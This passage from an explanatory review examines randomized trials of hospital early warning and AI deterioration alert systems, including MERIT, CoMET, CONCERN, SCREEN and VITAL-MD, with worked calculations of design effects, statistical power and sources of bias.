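In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients' nurses and doctors receive alerts, so any differences between the two groups in how ill the patients are or who looks after them should be due to luck. The outcome studies at RWJBarnabas and in Toronto were not randomized, and Kaiser Permanente's used randomization for only three of 19 hospitals. But randomized trials are hard to run, and most have been too small to show whether alerts reduce deaths.

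### Why researchers randomize wards

Researchers usually randomize whole wards or hospitals, called clusters, instead of individual patients. This limits contamination, which occurs when an alert about one patient changes how a nurse treats others. For example, a nurse who gets alerts for three of six patients may start checking all six more often. The three patients without alerts then share some of the benefit, so the trial underestimates it.

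Patients on the same ward share staff and often have similar illnesses, so 500 patients from one ward provide less information than 500 patients from many wards. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients in each cluster, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes due to differences between clusters. Suppose a trial has 20 wards with 500 patients each and ρ is 0.01. The design effect is 5.99, so the 10,000 patients provide as much information as about 1,670 patients randomized individually. Doubling the number of patients per ward would raise that figure only to about 1,820, while doubling the number of wards would raise it to about 3,340.

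The trial is even less precise because deaths are rare. If 2% of patients die and the alerts have no effect, each arm of this trial should have about 100 deaths. If patients were independent, the ratio of the two death rates would fall between 0.76 and 1.32 in 95% of such trials. With the design effect, the range widens to between 0.51 and 1.97. Even if the alerts prevented a quarter of all deaths, the ratio would usually fall within this wider range, and the trial would not detect the benefit.

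### Stepped-wedge trials

Hospitals that buy an alert system usually want it on every ward. A stepped-wedge trial allows this by giving every ward the system at a randomly assigned time. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial of sepsis alerts on 45 wards over ten two-month periods. In the first period, the software calculated alerts on every ward but did not display them. Five randomly chosen wards then switched on their alerts at the start of each new period, until all 45 had them. This schedule gives 225 two-month ward periods with visible alerts and 225 without.

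As in Kaiser Permanente's staggered rollout, researchers compare each ward with its own past and with wards that don't have alerts yet, and adjust for changes over time. Without this adjustment, a general trend in outcomes could look like an effect of the alerts, because only 5 wards have them in the second period and 40 have them in the ninth. *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* (Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues, 2016) used a stepped wedge because most earlier studies of electronic scores had only compared outcomes before and after the scores were introduced.

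Adjusting for calendar time works for changes that affect all the wards alike. SCREEN began in October 2019, so the pandemic arrived in its third period, when ten wards had alerts. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021), the hospitals gave some of the trial's wards over to COVID-19 patients. The adjustment can't fully correct for a change that affects a few wards much more than others.

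### MERIT and rapid response teams

The earliest large trial tested the response to deterioration rather than a score. In *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, the MERIT study investigators (2005) randomized 23 Australian hospitals, 12 to introduce a rapid response team and 11 to carry on as usual for six months. *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes of in-hospital patients?* gives the results.

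| Events per 1,000 patients | Without teams | With teams | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any of the events below | 5.86 | 5.31 | −0.26 (−2.45 to 1.92) |
| Cardiac arrest | 1.64 | 1.31 | −0.21 (−0.62 to 0.20) |
| Unplanned ICU admission | 4.68 | 4.19 | −0.14 (−2.33 to 2.06) |
| Unexpected death | 1.18 | 1.06 | −0.09 (−0.42 to 0.24) |

Every rate was lower with teams, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the combined outcome runs from 42% fewer events to 33% more, so MERIT did not establish whether the teams work.

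The MERIT trial rules out some of the larger claimed benefits. *A prospective before-and-after trial of a medical emergency team* reports that after a hospital introduced such a team, cardiac arrests fell 65%, from 63 to 22, and deaths fell from 302 to 222. The largest reduction in arrests within MERIT's confidence interval is about 38%. Either that hospital's team was exceptionally good, or something else improved there too.

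Haegdorens and colleagues later ran a stepped-wedge trial of a rapid response system, which included NEWS, in several hospitals. A 2019 paper on the trial attributes better monitoring and lower mortality to the system. The evidence on cardiac arrests is less encouraging. In a 2026 review of randomized trials, *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues pooled the arrests in this trial with those in MERIT and a trial of critical care outreach. The odds ratio was 0.94 (0.77–1.14), which is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

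### Two trials at Barnes-Jewish Hospital

Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis tested a computer-generated alert twice, with a different recipient each time. Bailey, Chen and colleagues (2013) ran a crossover trial on eight general wards between 2007 and 2011, reported in *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients*. On the wards with live alerts, the software sent a text page to the nurse manager. Patients who reached the threshold were 5.3 times as likely as others to move to the ICU (4.6–6.0), so the software identified patients at high risk. But the alerts did not change these patients' outcomes, as van der Vegt and colleagues note in their 2023 review.

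In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014) sent alerts directly to the rapid response team. The trial included 571 patients on eight medical units, and the software hid the alerts in the control group. ICU transfer rates were almost identical, at 17.8% with alerts and 18.2% without. The alerts did not reduce hospital deaths or the need for long-term care afterwards. Patients with alerts left hospital slightly sooner.

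The trial's 571 patients are too few to establish that the alerts failed. If the two groups were about the same size, the results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an ICU transfer to an increase of about half. The patients' own doctors and nurses called the team for 19.9% of the alert group and 16.5% of the control group, a difference that could also be due to chance.

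### The CoMET display

CoMET is a display that estimates a heart patient's risk of deteriorating from continuous heart monitoring, laboratory results and vital signs entered by nurses. It updates every 15 minutes. In *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021) planned to test it over 20 months and about 10,400 admissions on an 85-bed heart floor at the University of Virginia. They divided the beds into 14 clusters of about six and re-randomized the clusters every two months. Staff could see the score for some beds but not others.

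The trial did not require staff to respond to the score. Its guidelines suggested that a nurse assess any patient whose score rose by 2 or more within three hours, and the team expected each nurse to see such a rise about once every three shifts. The main outcome was the number of hours without an emergency ICU transfer, emergency intubation or surgery, cardiac arrest or death in the first 21 days. A patient with no event was assigned all 504 hours, and a patient who died was assigned 0.

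The results appeared in February 2026 in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*. The display did not improve patients' outcomes, according to the protocol of a newer trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

Two features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. The same nurses probably looked after beds with and without the display, so whatever they learned from the score could have helped patients in both groups. Yin and colleagues also rate the trial at high risk of bias because staff tended to move patients who seemed sicker into beds with the display. Under the protocol, a patient who changed beds left the analysis with no event recorded. These moves therefore removed likely events from the control group, which made the display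 look less effective than it was.

Showing staff a risk score without requiring them to respond has worked in another setting. Keim-Malpass and colleagues cite a randomized trial in more than 3,000 very premature babies, in which displaying a score based on the heartbeat cut deaths by 20%. Those babies were in intensive care, where a nurse is nearly always close by.

### CONCERN

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested CONCERN, the score that uses nurses' recording habits. The trial randomized 74 ordinary wards and ICUs at four hospitals in two health systems in the northeastern US. On 37 of these units, nurses, doctors and other prescribers saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name and could click on it for the reasons. Staff on the other 37 units saw no icon. The hospitals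 kept all their existing rules about when to call for help.

Each health system ran the trial for a year, the first from October 2020 and the second from October 2021. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays of more than 24 hours. The team left out patients in palliative care and those who had a do-not-resuscitate or comfort care order before any of the events the trial counted.

| First event in the stay | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
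| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.37%) | 128 (0.46%) | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unplanned ICU transfer | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |

A hazard ratio compares the rate of an event in two groups, among patients who haven't yet had it. The hazard ratio for death with CONCERN was 0.644, a 35.6% lower rate. Unplanned ICU transfers rose by about a quarter, which could explain the lower death rate if doctors moved patients early enough to help. Readmissions within 30 days hardly changed.

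The preprint also reports that stays were 11.2% shorter, although its ratio of 0.914 implies 8.6%. The team published a correction in 2026, after the trial had appeared in *Nature Medicine*. Yin and colleagues give the corrected ratio as 0.96 (0.93–0.99), a reduction of 4%, or about seven hours in a week-long stay. They still describe the risk of death as lower with CONCERN. The mortality figures in the table come from the preprint.

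### How far to trust the fall in deaths

A 36% reduction is more than twice the 16% at Kaiser Permanente, which used remote nurses, dedicated rapid response nurses and set procedures. It would be surprising if a coloured icon had a much larger effect without extra staff.

The death count leaves out patients who died after another event in the table. In each group, the four events and the discharges alive add up exactly to the number of stays, so each stay is counted only once, under its first event. A patient who moved to the ICU and later died there counts as a transfer, not a death. Most patients who have a cardiac arrest in hospital die, and most of those deaths are probably missing from the count too.

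This matters because CONCERN increased transfers. Based on the adjusted ratios, the CONCERN group had about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more ICU transfers than expected. If a fifth of the extra transferred patients later died, the real reduction would be about 80 deaths, which is still a large effect. Fewer patients in the CONCERN group had any of the four events (6.9% compared with 8.4%), so relabelling can't explain the whole difference. A count of all deaths in each group would show the actual difference in mortality.

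The exclusions could also have biased the results in CONCERN's favor, much as counting only unanticipated deaths could have favored CHARTwatch in Toronto. If a red icon prompts an earlier do-not-resuscitate order and the patient then dies, that death is not counted. The team excluded 18,156 of 79,049 stays for all reasons combined.

By chance, the CONCERN group had fewer ICUs than the usual-care group (9 versus 12), and its patients had slightly fewer long-term illnesses. Both differences favoured the CONCERN group, but adjusting for them barely changed the hazard ratio, which was 0.636 before adjustment. Patients also moved between CONCERN and usual-care units, and the analysis assigned each death to the unit where the patient had spent most of the 12-hour shift in which they died.

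The confidence interval is probably too narrow. Rossetti and colleagues state that they accounted for clustering by unit, but an interval calculated from the two death counts alone, as if all 446 deaths were independent, also runs from 0.53 to 0.78. The same calculation reproduces the published intervals for cardiac arrests and ICU transfers almost exactly, so the adjustment for clustering evidently changed almost nothing. The corrected interval for length of stay is more than twice as wide as the original, which suggests the original was too narrow as well.

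Clustering would have to multiply the variance by more than five to make the fall in deaths statistically insignificant. With about 820 stays per unit, a ρ of 0.005 would be enough, half the value in the earlier example. That may be too high for an event as rare as these deaths, especially after adjusting for whether the unit was an ICU. Rossetti and colleagues originally planned to compare units over time, but switched to analysing individual patients because so many moved between units. Comparing the death rates of the 37 units in one group with those of the 37 in the other would be a cruder test, but it would show how much the units varied.

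CONCERN probably reduced deaths, but by less than 36%. The result still needs repeating, preferably in hospitals that had no part in building the score, because the two health systems in the trial also supplied the data used to develop it.

### Alerts for sepsis and from heart tracings

The SCREEN alerts used the quick SOFA, a three-item bedside check for sepsis. They went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the patient's doctors. The bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge them. The main outcome was death in hospital within 90 days, and the planned sample was 65,250 patients.

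SCREEN's result favoured the alerts. When Yin and colleagues added the trial to their pooled estimate for rule-based alerts, the odds ratio for death moved from 0.91 to 0.86 and the interval narrowed from 0.35–2.30 to 0.53–1.41. These figures imply an odds ratio of about 0.84 for SCREEN. Given its size, SCREEN alone would have a much narrower interval. The pooled interval stays wide because the model assumes that the effect of alerts varies between hospitals, and two trials provide little information about how much it varies.

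*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a Taiwanese trial of software that reads electrocardiograms and warns the doctor if a patient has a high risk of dying. The trial included 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group had died, a hazard ratio of 0.83 (0.70–0.99). Doctors would have to use the system for about 140 patients to prevent one death.

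The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk ECGs, as expected if the alerts caused it. Their hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53–0.90), and those in the alert group received more intensive care. Their risk of cardiac death was also 93% lower with alerts (0.2% compared with 2.4%), but this reduction is implausibly large. The confidence interval is so wide (0.01–0.56) that the alert group probably had only one such death.

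The main result only just excludes no effect. An ECG alert also differs somewhat from an early warning score because it comes after a doctor has ordered a test and estimates the risk of death over months, while a ward score follows a patient through the day. But the trial shows that a software warning can change what doctors do and that some patients live longer as a result.

### The network meta-analysis

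Yin and colleagues found 28 randomized trials of technology for spotting deterioration outside intensive care. Only nine met their strict definition of digital surveillance, and six of those, with 13,716 observations, supplied the main estimates for deaths. The reviewers divided the systems into rule-based alerts, predictive models and continuous monitoring of vital signs by sensors.

No trial had compared these types with one another, so the team used a network meta-analysis, which compares them through the usual-care groups they have in common. Against usual care, the odds ratio for death was 0.70 for continuous monitoring and 1.22 for predictive models. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.57 for continuous monitoring against predictive models, with an interval of 0.23 to 1.45 that combines the uncertainty of both estimates.

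| Compared with usual care | Odds ratio for death | Odds ratio for unplanned ICU transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based alerts | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Predictive models | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

Yin and colleagues decided beforehand that an odds ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 would mean a difference too small to matter. Every interval in the table extends past both ends of that range, so each type of system could be clearly helpful or clearly harmful. They had very low confidence in all of these estimates. They judged three of the nine strict trials to be at high risk of bias and only one to be at low risk.

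The ratio of 1.22 for deaths with predictive models comes from two trials, Kollef's with 571 patients and CoMET. Staff in CoMET moved sicker patients into the beds with the display, so the ratio is not good evidence that AI alerts kill patients. The rule-based estimate comes from a single trial of a sepsis alert. The favourable figure for continuous monitoring is also uncertain. A separate analysis that weighted the monitoring trials differently found a ratio of 0.98 for deaths, and the 927 patients were only 11% of the number needed for a firm answer.

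CONCERN isn't in the network, although it had more than four times as many observations as the six trials combined. Its results mix wards with ICUs, and Yin and colleagues kept hazard ratios apart from odds ratios. The two kinds of ratio are nearly the same for events as rare as these deaths, which allows a rough estimate of the result with CONCERN included. If the effect varies between hospitals as much as the model suggests, the estimate for predictive models drops from 1.22 to about 0.85, with an interval of roughly 0.55 to 1.3. If the effect is the same everywhere, CONCERN gets most of the weight because of its size, and the estimate is about 0.7. Whether predictive models look slightly harmful or slightly helpful therefore depends on whether this one trial is included, so the review can't support a claim that they don't work.

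Older evidence is no more decisive. Kim and colleagues cite a Cochrane review, a systematic review held to strict standards, which concluded that conventional scores and rapid response systems may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests or deaths on adult wards.

### Why the trials and the other studies disagree

Most non-randomized studies report fewer deaths with alerts, unlike most randomized trials. Bias in the non-randomized studies explains part of the difference. The before-and-after study of an emergency team reported a larger effect on cardiac arrests than any value in MERIT's confidence interval, and the apparent effect at Kaiser Permanente shrank once the researchers adjusted for trends and case mix.

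Low power explains more of it. The number of deaths a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is roughly:

deaths needed = 31 / (ln HR)²

If the true hazard ratio is 0.84, as Escobar and colleagues found at Kaiser Permanente, a trial needs about 1,030 deaths to detect the effect, before any allowance for clustering. CONCERN recorded 446 deaths as first events. If 3% of patients died in the six trials in the network, those trials had about 410 deaths in total, spread over three kinds of system.

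Trials that count every patient on a ward have a smaller effect to detect, because the Kaiser Permanente figure applies only to patients who reached the alert threshold. If half of all deaths occur among such patients and alerts prevent 16% of those, total deaths on the ward fall by only 8%. A trial would need to record about 4,500 deaths to detect that reduction.

The larger trials found effects similar to those in the better non-randomized studies. SCREEN's odds ratio was about 0.84 and the ECG trial's hazard ratio was 0.83, both close to Kaiser Permanente's 0.84. The null results come mostly from trials that could not have detected an effect of that size.

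Another common explanation is that alerts fail when nobody has to act on them. The trials support this less well than one might expect.

| Trial | What staff received | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bailey and colleagues | page to the nurse manager | no difference |
| Kollef and colleagues | message to the rapid response team | no reduction |
| CoMET | score on a display, no required response | no improvement |
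| CONCERN | coloured icon, no new procedures | 36% lower |
| SCREEN | alert that a nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge | about 15% lower |
| Lin and colleagues | report and warning to the doctor | 17% lower |

CoMET and CONCERN both left the response to staff and got opposite results. Kollef and colleagues sent alerts to the people best placed to act, but deaths did not fall. The response probably matters, but these trials can't show how much because they also differ in their patients, scores and size. A hospital would learn more from a trial that sent the same alert to every ward and randomized the response.

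### VITAL-MD

VITAL-MD, a stepped-wedge trial in South Korea, should help to show what a better score adds when the response stays the same. It tests DeepCARS at four university hospitals that already had rapid response systems. DeepCARS replaces each hospital's conventional score, and the hospitals hire no extra staff and change no procedures. The researchers set each hospital's threshold to keep the number of alerts about the same as before. The trial enrolled patients between April 2025 and March 2026, and Kim and colleagues, some of whom work for DeepCARS's maker, VUNO, expect the results in 2027.

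The trial covers about 72,695 patients, but to avoid diluting the effect, the main analysis includes only the roughly 7,000 who reach the alert threshold. The primary outcome is cardiac arrest on a general ward. As at RWJBarnabas, more frequent observations could bring low-risk patients over the threshold and lower the event rate among flagged patients without any benefit. The team plans to compare flagged and unflagged patients before and after the switch, which should reveal such a shift if it is large.

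The trial also has only four hospitals. They can switch to DeepCARS in just 24 orders, so even if the actual order gave the most favourable result, that would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Kim and colleagues accepted only hospitals that had never used DeepCARS, which is hard to reconcile with including Inha University Hospital, where Park and colleagues studied staff responses to DeepCARS alerts from 2023.

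The planned size of VITAL-MD depends on optimistic assumptions. The team assumed that 6.7% of flagged patients would have a cardiac arrest under usual care and that DeepCARS would prevent 40% of these arrests. In the earlier study at Inha, only about 1.6% of flagged patients had an arrest. The study of three other Korean hospitals estimated a 21% reduction, and even that may have been too high. If the true rate is 1.6%, the trial will record about 90 arrests instead of about 375 and could easily miss a real benefit.
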